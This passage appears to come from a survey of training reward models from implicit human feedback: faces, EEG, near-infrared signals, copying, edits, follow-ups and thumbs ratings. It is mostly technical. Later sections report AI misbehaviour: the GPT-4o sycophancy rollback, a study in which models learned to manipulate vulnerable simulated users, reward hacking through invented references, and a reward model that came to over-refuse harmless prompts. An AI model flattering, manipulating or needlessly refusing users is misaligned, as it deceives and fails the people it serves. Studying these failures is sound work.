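Timing is also a problem, because people react after a variable delay and sometimes in anticipation. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used near-infrared imaging, in which a headband shines light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. This signal lags by five to seven seconds. Someone reading 200 words a minute gets through about 20 words in that time, so a developer can't tell which word caused the reaction without also knowing what the person was reading several seconds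 earlier.

### Learning from faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a way to label facial reactions. They showed 17 people a game in which a computer-controlled bus gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Each person's pay depended on the bus's score, so the researchers could assume that people wanted it to do well. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask anyone to teach the bus.

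Software measured facial muscle and head movements in the video. A neural network then used a short stretch of video around each event to predict which of the three rewards the bus had just received. The network had no information about the game and did not label emotions.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 78% and was the only one to do significantly better than chance.

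The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same people. In a live test with ten new people, the bus used their reactions to update its estimate of the rewards as it played. It scored better than a random player in nine sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of rewards that leads to optimal play. Guessing would probably have achieved this in about three sessions, since two of the six possible rankings put the passenger first. The results are promising, but there were only ten short sessions, and a random player is easy to beat.

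The participants also had money at stake and nothing else to watch, whereas a rater reading about tax law may show no facial expression.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a program to play a version of Super Mario. They rewarded or punished the program by pressing keys while a camera recorded their faces. Only the keypresses trained the program during the visit, because decoding faces live was too difficult. The researchers later trained a model to predict the keypresses from the faces and showed in a simulation that the program could learn from these predictions alone.

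The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would help train the program, because those visitors exaggerated their expressions. But an exaggerated smile is closer to an explicit judgment than to an implicit signal, so raters who have to exaggerate could just as well give their judgment by pressing a button.

### Faces and voices in conversations with language models

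*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to train a small conversational model on facial expressions. The first rewards each utterance according to how a classifier labels the listener's expression. The second uses the expressions to help divide an explicit rating of the whole conversation among its utterances. The second seems a better use of facial expressions, because the explicit rating still determines the total reward.

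The same work measures how well a reward model matches facial reactions by comparing its average reward for utterances that got a positive expression with its average reward for the rest. This assumes that a positive expression means the listener liked the utterance. A reward model trained on expressions could do well on this measure even if the assumption were false.

*Aura* (2026) uses webcam recordings of faces to change how a language model responds during a conversation, rather than to train a reward model. In a user study, it led to shorter interactions than GPT-4o and Llama 3 did, and to the highest learning gains. Some users found it "weird" when the system intervened without being asked. The model that chose the interventions had learned from synthetic data, so the result doesn't show that real facial reactions make good training data.

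Very little published work uses tone of voice, heart rate or similar bodily signals as feedback for language or image models. Cui and colleagues counted tone of voice as implicit feedback but tested only faces and head movements. *Aura* lists tone of voice among the cues that its webcam may miss.

### Whether a face shows an emotion

*Aura* also warns that facial expressions may not reliably reflect what a person feels, citing a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often meant something other than anger. Cui and colleagues similarly note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

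A signal can predict preferences better than chance and still be of little use. Suppose raters like half of all answers, and smile at 30% of those they like and 15% of those they dislike, perhaps because some mistakes are funny. They then like 67% of the answers they smile at, but they smile at fewer than a quarter of all answers. They like 45% of the rest, which is so close to the overall 50% that the absence of a smile is almost uninformative.

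EMPATHIC partly avoids the dispute because it predicts rewards directly from facial movements. It would work even if people grimaced at every success, as long as they did so consistently. A classifier trained to recognise "happy" faces would misread those grimaces. However, what EMPATHIC learns may depend on the situation, because people who frown when a bus crashes may also frown in concentration while reading an excellent proof.

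### Error signals in the brain

When people notice an error, their brains produce a brief electrical response called an error-related potential, which electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three simple games, making a move every 1.5 seconds.

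The decoder classified each move as right or wrong from about 0.8 seconds of EEG. Its average AUC was 0.77, 0.83 and 0.89 in the three games. AUC is the chance that a decoder gives a random wrong move a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. A decoder trained on a game about catching eggs reached an AUC of 0.81 on a maze game without retraining. The researchers call this zero-shot learning, although the decoder had already learned from the same person's brain activity.

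For the main test, each person watched 20 sample games before the program started learning. The researchers turned the decoded labels into a reward and added it to the game's reward for winning. The program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals. It also needed 76% fewer labelled moves than it would have if someone had watched every step of its training.

The decoder made many mistakes, so the researchers reduced the weight of the extra reward over time, from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. By then the program was learning almost entirely from winning and losing. A chatbot has no equivalent of winning and losing to learn from instead, so errors in the decoder would do more lasting damage.

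On average, the maze decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones. If it worked equally well on text and one sentence in five contained a mistake, only 38% of the sentences it flagged would be wrong, because correct sentences would be four times as common and it would flag 30% of them.

Xu and colleagues argue that brain signals are better than manual labels. In a separate experiment, online workers pressed keys to label a program's moves. After the researchers excluded inattentive workers, the rest still correctly labelled only 53% of wrong moves at the slowest speed. But raters comparing chatbot answers don't have to decide every 1.5 seconds. A rater who doesn't know that hot water shrinks wool also won't notice when an answer gets this wrong, so there may be no error signal to record.

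Most later work is still on robots and games. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for treating the error signal as a yes or no, and notes that many need calibration for each user. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses near-infrared brain recordings to estimate how well a robot is doing, then uses that estimate to guide the robot's training.

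### Steering an image generator with EEG

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes work closer to chatbots. The interface is meant for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with motor neurone disease, but all the participants were healthy.

Ten people each judged 130 images generated from prompts. They read the prompt for five seconds, saw the image with the prompt for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then judged the image again, and the researchers discarded any trial in which the two answers differed. The decoder used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up hand movement.

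The best decoder, pretrained by other researchers on a large collection of EEG recordings, matched the button press 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without the electrodes over the front of the head, an area that earlier research links to judgment. Discarding the inconsistent trials probably made the task easier, but those are the trials where a second signal would be most useful for detecting momentary noise.

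The system keeps the image if the decoder gives at least a 50% probability that the person is satisfied. Otherwise, a language model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator produces a new image. This can happen up to five times. The EEG provides no information about what is wrong with the image, and the process doesn't permanently change the language model or the image generator.

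Five people tested this with seven image generators, and results improved for all seven. The share of images that satisfied the testers rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% for Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the EEG. Suppose rewriting the prompt had no effect, and every new GPT-4o image had the same 65% chance of satisfying the person. A decoder that was right 80% of the time would still raise the success rate to about 88% by rejecting most of the bad images. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL gives a success rate of only 10%, so most of the improvement there probably came from better prompts, which don't require a brain signal.

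Scores kept rising over the five rounds, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the EEG was guiding the process. But scores would also rise if the language model simply improved the prompt each time. The researchers didn't compare their system with one that always rewrites the prompt or one that stops at random.

They also don't report accuracy for people outside the training data, and they say performance is still limited without calibration for each person. For raters who can press a button, the decoder records their judgment less accurately than the button does. If its output randomly differs from their judgment one time in five, the effect is the same as flipping 20% of their labels.

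### Brain signals during a conversation

A pilot study of spoken conversations, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), was less successful. It recorded only four people, two for each of two decoders. The researchers calibrated the first decoder, which measured mental workload, on subtraction problems and then applied it while an AI system asked people to spell increasingly difficult words. Decoded workload rose clearly for one person. For the other, it rose and then fell, and the overall trend could have been due to chance.

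The second decoder was meant to detect agreement. In its calibration task, a cursor moved towards or away from a target, and the decoder distinguished the two kinds of move with accuracies of 67% and 64%. The participants then heard sentences whose endings varied in how expected they were, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the final words, and the researchers did not analyse it further.

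They suggest that judging whether a word fits a sentence may be too different from judging a cursor movement. Even a decoder that detected unexpected words might not measure agreement, because a correct answer can surprise the person who asked.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes using brain recordings at a few especially valuable steps in training large models, an approach he calls reinforcement learning from human brain. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, acknowledges that the approach is largely unexplored for high-level thinking.

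### Accuracy on new people

The near-infrared study gives the clearest comparison between people in the decoder's training data and new people. Santaniello and colleagues recruited 25 people, who either watched a program perform a task or controlled it themselves. The decoder was used to distinguish good performance from poor. The table gives the decoder's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 0.50.

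| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On new people, the average score was 0.49, no better than guessing. Calibrating on about 20% of each new person's data raised the average to 0.55. That is a gain of only about 0.06, although the paper describes it as 17%. Decoders trained on a single person scored 0.79 on that person's other recordings, but none worked on anyone else.

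Even the decoder's scores for people it was trained on may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, so neighbouring windows share more than half their data. If they split the windows randomly between training and test sets, some of the test data was also in the training data.

Some of the variation comes from the equipment, since a sensor sits in a slightly different place on each person's head. People also differ in how strongly they react and how interested they are. Several participants called watching the games "boring", which may have weakened their signals. Boredom could also weaken the signals of paid raters who compare hundreds of pairs of answers.

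EMPATHIC's live test is the best evidence here that a decoder can work on new people without calibration. But the decoder only had to identify three kinds of event, and it did so by combining many reactions over a whole game. A reward model needs a judgment on each answer, and a rater normally reads an answer only once.

Calibration also requires some of the labour that implicit signals are supposed to save. A rater would have to judge perhaps a hundred answers explicitly before the decoder could start, and a decoder fitted to those judgments would also learn the rater's idiosyncrasies. Developers could instead calibrate with answers that contain planted mistakes, as the game studies do with bad moves, but this would only capture reactions to mistakes the rater notices.

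### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Companies in the European Union may not use most of these methods on paid raters. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science, partly because emotional expression varies between cultures, situations and individuals.

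The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way someone types, so it does not cover inferring emotions from the content of a written message. Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes virtual workplaces, and a call centre, for example, may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. A company that recorded its raters in the same way would be in a very similar position.

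The Act counts satisfaction as an emotion, so a system that used a webcam or EEG to decode whether paid raters were satisfied with an answer would probably be illegal. The raters' consent wouldn't change this, because the ban has no exception for it. Arguing that a decoder like EMPATHIC predicts a score rather than identifying an emotion seems a weak defense if the score is supposed to represent the rater's satisfaction.

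The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a company could still check whether raters were too tired to judge well, subject to other laws on privacy and employment. Using webcam gaze to check whether raters had read the whole answer wouldn't involve inferring an emotion either. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which should allow university studies with paid participants to continue. The workplace ban doesn't apply to people using a chatbot at home, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires companies to tell people when it is being used on them.

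## What users do with an answer: copying, editing, replying and rating

People who use a chatbot copy some answers, edit others, reply with complaints or click a thumbs-up button. Companies can record all of this without a webcam or electrodes. The records also come from people who wanted the answer, whereas a paid rater may have no use for it. But most users never react in a way that reveals what they thought, and those who do are not a random sample.

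### Why silence is not dislike

People usually have to copy code to use it, but someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may love the answer and have no reason to copy it. A reward model trained to score every uncopied answer as bad will learn to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people tend to paste elsewhere.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. If p is the probability that a user likes a given answer and t the probability that they are inclined to act, then

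$$P(\text{copy}) = p \times t$$

Suppose 60% of users like a code answer and half of those copy it, while 80% like a chat answer and a tenth of those copy it.

| Answer | Users who like it (p) | Inclination to copy (t) | Copy rate | Share of non-copiers who like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Chat | 80% | 10% | 8% | 78% |

Users copy the code answer almost four times as often as the chat answer, although fewer of them like it. Dividing each copy rate by the inclination to copy (t) gives the share of users who like the answer (p), which is 0.30/0.5 = 60% for code and 0.08/0.1 = 80% for chat. The last column, p(1−t)/(1−pt), is the share of non-copiers who liked the answer. For the chat answer, counting non-copiers as dissatisfied would be wrong more than three times out of four.

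Copy rates can also mislead when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Users are more likely to copy a finished email than advice on how to write it, even if they find the advice more useful. A policy trained on copy rates could learn to put everything into a form that people can paste.

### Estimating the inclination to copy

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one small network to estimate p and another to estimate t. For each uncopied answer, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that the user liked the answer. The uncopied chat answer in the table would count as 78% liked and 22% disliked. The method then updates both networks and repeats the calculation. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is correct on average if these probabilities are correct.

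That condition is hard to meet, because copies only reveal the product of p and t. An 8% copy rate could mean that 80% of users like the answer and a tenth of those copy it, or that 10% like it and four-fifths of those copy it. Swapping the two networks would fit the data equally well, so the copies alone can't determine which network has learned preference. Small errors in the inclination to copy also matter. If we put it at 14% instead of 10% for the chat answer, that answer's corrected approval falls to 57%, below that of the code.

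Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated copying. They took three datasets with explicit ratings, divided the answers into liked and disliked, and hid some of the "liked" labels as though users hadn't copied those answers. The table gives R² on unaltered test labels. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
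|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of 14 existing corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Policies trained on these rewards also improved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers on HarmBench was 83.8% when uncopied answers counted as disliked, 90.6% with the best existing correction tested, and 92.6% with ImplicitRM.

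However, the simulation seems to leave out the difference between code and chat. It hid positive labels at random, so every liked answer was equally likely to be copied, whatever its kind. With enough data, copy rates would then rank answers correctly even without a correction, and some of the improvement in R² may come from correcting the scale of the scores. Testing the harder case, where users copy some kinds of answer more than others, would require real copying data and users' opinions of the answers they didn't copy.

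A developer could collect such opinions by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer, then counting how many of those who liked it had copied it. This would estimate t for each kind of answer if the users who respond resemble those who don't.

ImplicitRM also assumes that users never copy an answer they dislike. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception, and people may also copy a ridiculous answer to show a friend. Even users who like an answer usually copy it before trying it, so they may copy instructions to wash a jumper in hot water before finding out that it shrinks.

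### Learning from follow-up messages

A user's later message can show how the advice turned out. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. A language model classified 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages as negative feedback, 1% as positive feedback and 82% as having no clear feedback.

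For the full dataset, the researchers rated answers on five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, reasoning that it shows engagement. They relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a similar exchange nearby in the conversation. After removing the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 labelled answers.

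The reward model, WildReward, learns to predict the probability that an answer belongs above each of the three boundaries between the four remaining levels. Its score is one plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores can be compared across prompts, because they predict a level of satisfaction.

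Interpreting the messages is hard. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. That share is higher than the 18% above partly because they count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. "What temperature should the water be?" could therefore count as mild approval for Peng and colleagues but as a complaint for Liu and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

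Users also complain when a chatbot is right. Peng and colleagues found 572 complaints about justified refusals and corrected the labels, which make up about 0.3% of the dataset. With this correction, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal for 90.4% of the sensitive prompts in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 28.5% without it. But accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so part of the effect was a general preference for refusing.

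The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length mislead a reward model. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, WildReward scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. The comparison is imperfect because WildReward started from a newer language model than the others.

The researchers also used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with a version of DPO that keeps generating new answers. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, supplied the scores.

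For the same number of labels, reward models were consistently more accurate when the labels came from ten times as many users. This may be because personal tastes average out, but more users also ask about more subjects, which could explain the result too.

### Using the content of a complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether a policy learns more from the content of a user's complaint than from the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, using either the user's complaint or the original prompt alone. They then trained two older language models on the results. As a control, they trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts. They also tried KTO, which makes answers with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions,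 and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users.

| Training data | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
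| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint improved results on MT-Bench but made them much worse on WildBench. WildBench scores were highest with random prompts, so even selecting conversations where users were unhappy didn't help there. Much of the gain over the untrained models probably came from imitating a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

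Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some of this praise was part of an attempt to get the model to do something harmful. Rewarding every praised answer would reinforce the model's compliance with such requests.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without a reward model or a rewritten answer. They show the policy the original prompt together with the user's later message, and calculate how probable each word of its original answer now seems. The adjustment for a word is

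$$\log\frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt and follow-up})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

Suppose the policy recommended hot water and the user replied, "That shrank my jumper." If conditioning on this reply lowers the policy's probability of "hot" from 0.5 to 0.1, the adjustment is log 0.2, or −1.61, and training makes "hot" less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, most probabilities stay about the same, so the policy learns little.

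Training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, from 49.3 to 51.9. Its score on the hard prompts in ArenaHard rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With randomly selected conversations, the AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, but the hard-prompt score fell to 13.4. These changes are modest, but neither score showed the large drop that Liu and colleagues saw when they used complaints.

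This method depends on the policy's ability to judge the user's reply. If a user wrongly insists that wool needs hot water and the policy tends to agree, training will make the mistake more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Learning from edits

An edit is more specific than a copy or a complaint because the user supplies the text they wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use an edit. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a comparison that the edited version wins, and the amount of editing is a penalty that the policy should reduce.

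Which of these works best depends on how thoroughly people edit. If they fix everything, imitating the edited text is a good choice. If they fix only the worst part, the edited text is still flawed, but it is probably better than the original, so comparing the two is still useful.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two uses with a language model acting as the user. The simulated user had hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format, and edited the policy's summaries and emails to match. A thorough user applied all the preferences, while a less thorough one applied only some. At test time the user was always thorough, and the researchers measured how much it edited relative to the length of the answer.

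The untrained policy's summaries needed 0.95 units of editing. Training on a thorough user's edits reduced this to 0.54 with imitation but raised it to 1.08 with DPO. Training on partial edits reduced it to 0.93 with imitation and 0.83 with DPO. Combining the two losses worked far better, reducing it to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones. For emails, however, DPO alone was best, at 0.34 with both kinds of user. These results support combining different uses of an edit, but they provide little evidence about how real people edit.

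The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how serious a mistake was. Changing "hot" to "cold" saves the jumper but affects only one word, while making the same answer friendlier may affect every sentence. A simple copy count gives an answer no credit when the user does nothing with it, but this approach treats an unedited answer as perfect, even if the user gave up and wrote their own.

### Thumbs and the people who click them

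A thumbs-up is an explicit judgment, but it belongs with usage data because users choose whether to rate anything, while paid raters must judge every pair they are assigned. Since a user may never use the rating buttons, we can infer as little from a missing thumbs-up as from a user not copying an answer.

When some users rate answers much more often than others, a small group can supply most of the ratings. Suppose 10% of users are easily pleased and rate 20% of the answers they receive, while everyone else rates 1%. The easily pleased users then supply 69% of the ratings. Suppose also that 90% of them like flattering answers, compared with 30% of the other users. Only 36% of all users then like flattery, but 71% of the ratings on flattering answers are positive.

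More clicks won't fix this, because they come from the same mixture of people. The reward model learns the tastes of the most active users instead of those of a few paid raters. The company can at least count how often each user rates answers and weight each rating in inverse proportion to that frequency, which returns the approval rate in this example to 36%.

That correction assumes that how much someone likes an answer doesn't affect whether they rate it. If people rate mainly when they are delighted or furious, one frequency per user isn't enough, and we again have to estimate t. Weighting also can't recover the opinions of people who never rate, and it can't remove a liking for flattery that most users share.

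### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believed that the user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

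OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

The safety checks failed because they tested whether people were pleased, and a policy that has learned to please people will do well on such a test, even with new testers. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The results looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

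### Policies that single out susceptible users

A policy can get better ratings by manipulating only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others.

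Average approval would hardly reveal manipulation of a small group of users. If manipulation raises approval from 50% to 100% among 2% of users, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Giving frequent raters less weight wouldn't help, because even if everyone rates equally often, the policy can gain from manipulating these users as long as something in the conversation identifies them.

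The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and filtering out harmful answers with another language model. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the policies learned subtler forms of manipulation.

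## When a second signal removes an error and when it moves it

A second signal reduces an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. Signals from one person usually share a lot of error, because a taste or a misreading affects them all. Some signals also add errors that the explicit choice didn't have, such as those caused by differences in reading speed.

### How much a second measurement helps

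Suppose two measurements of an answer's quality have errors e₁ and e₂, each with variance s², and the correlation between the errors is c. Averaging the measurements also averages the errors, which leaves a variance of

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)=\frac{s^2+s^2+2cs^2}{4}=\frac{s^2(1+c)}{2}$$

Averaging two equally noisy measurements leaves half the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (c = 0) and 90% of it if c = 0.8. With n measurements, the remaining share is c + (1−c)/n, so at c = 0.8 even an unlimited number would leave 80%, as much as 1.25 independent measurements would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe the general result that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

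Psychologists have measured how much the errors in one person's repeated guesses overlap. Vul and Pashler asked people to guess eight numbers, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a replication and lists the original results. When the second guess followed immediately, the mean squared error was 555 for the first guess, 638 for the second and 508 for their average. With a three-week delay between guesses, the errors were 542, 610 and 447. These results imply a c of about 0.70 without the delay and 0.55 with it, counting any constant bias as part of the overlap.

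At c = 0.55, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would leave 55% of the original error, while averaging one guess each from two people with unrelated errors would leave 50%. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found much the same. According to *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a university summary of their work, averaging many estimates from one person rarely beat averaging two from different people.

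The formula for two measurements assumes that both are equally noisy, but implicit signals are usually much noisier than explicit choices. Even a useful signal can make the estimate worse if it gets too much weight. Suppose a choice has an error variance of 1 and a gaze measure has an unrelated error with a variance of 4. A simple average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the choice alone. Giving the choice 80% of the weight and gaze 20% reduces the variance to 0.8.

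Developers rarely know c for a new signal. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies decisions where each source is well understood but their correlation is unknown. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, a strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the rest. Deciding which of two answers is better can have this form. The guarantee covers the worst possible correlation, so a developer who measures the correlation may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to add signals by default.

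### What signals from one person have in common

A rater's perceived difference between two answers is q + b + u + e, where q is the difference in quality, b is bias that raters share, u is the rater's own idiosyncrasy and e is momentary noise. If a brain decoder measured the same rater's satisfaction, its output would contain the same b and u but different noise. Averaging that output with the rater's explicit choice could reduce e, but it would not remove b or u.

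A second signal may share even the noise in a rater's choices. If a rater clicks the wrong button, a brain signal might still show which answer they wanted. But if they skimmed past the words "hot water" in washing instructions that would ruin a jumper, their choice, speed and smile will probably all favour that answer. Gaze is different because it can measure the skimming that caused the mistake, not just the mistaken preference.

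A developer can sometimes measure an error separately and subtract it. For example, a rater's reading speed on neutral text could help correct their response times. A shared preference for longer answers is harder to subtract, because someone first has to find out how much of that preference reflects quality, and the raters' signals don't contain that information.

Echenique and colleagues use response time to average tastes across people. Response time can show that a rater strongly prefers bulleted steps, but measuring the strength of that preference doesn't make it less personal.

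### Predicting a choice and judging quality

A reward model can get better at predicting raters' labels while getting worse at identifying the better answer. Suppose raters choose the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs and a longer but worse answer in the other 30. A reward model that always identifies the better answer matches only 70 labels. Another model, trained with dwell time, has learned raters' preference for length. It matches 65 of their 70 good choices and 25 of their 30 bad ones. It therefore matches 90 of the 100 labels, but it scores the better answer higher in only 70 pairs (the 65 good choices it matched and the 5 bad ones it didn't).

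*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the preference data. Suppose 80% of answers with references are acceptable, compared with 50% of those without. A reward for references predicts acceptability quite well. But if the policy learns to add invented references to every answer, the share of acceptable answers might fall to 30%. The paper constructs a simple case like this, where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

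If gaze shows that a rater missed the hot water, a model that uses gaze may correctly prefer the other answer, but a test against the rater's labels would count that as a mistake. Accuracy on labels is therefore a reasonable goal for predicting what a particular person will click, but a poor test of whether a signal has corrected their errors.

### Using a signal that exists only in training

Nobody has read the new answers that a reward model scores, so developers can use gaze or response time only during training. They can do this in at least four ways.

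One way to use a second signal is to give some labels less weight in the loss. This can reduce momentary noise. For example, if gaze identifies random clicks by people who didn't read the answers, developers can give those labels zero weight. Weighting can reduce idiosyncrasy only by giving less influence to people with unusual tastes. It can reduce shared bias only if some raters lack the bias and the signal identifies them. If most raters stop early and favour answers with good openings, for instance, giving more weight to those who read to the end would help. The correction by Wang and colleagues for users' inclination to copy also changes how much each label counts, but it can't show whether users were right to like an answer.

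Developers can also soften a label by training the model towards a probability below 1, as cDPO does. The target can differ between labels. The small retest of ChatGPT users suggests about 85% for "much better" choices and 71% for "slightly better" ones. Developers could also set targets by response time if they first measured how often fast and slow choices change on a retest.

Softening limits the damage from momentary noise, but each label still favours the same answer, so idiosyncrasy and shared bias remain.

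A third approach trains the reward model to predict the signal from the text as an extra task:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on choices} + \lambda \times \text{loss on the signal}$$

Like GazeReward's predicted gaze, this may give the network a better description of the text when comparisons are scarce. But it doesn't correct any labels, so it doesn't directly reduce any of the three errors. If λ is too large, the reward model may become better at predicting reading difficulty than preferences.

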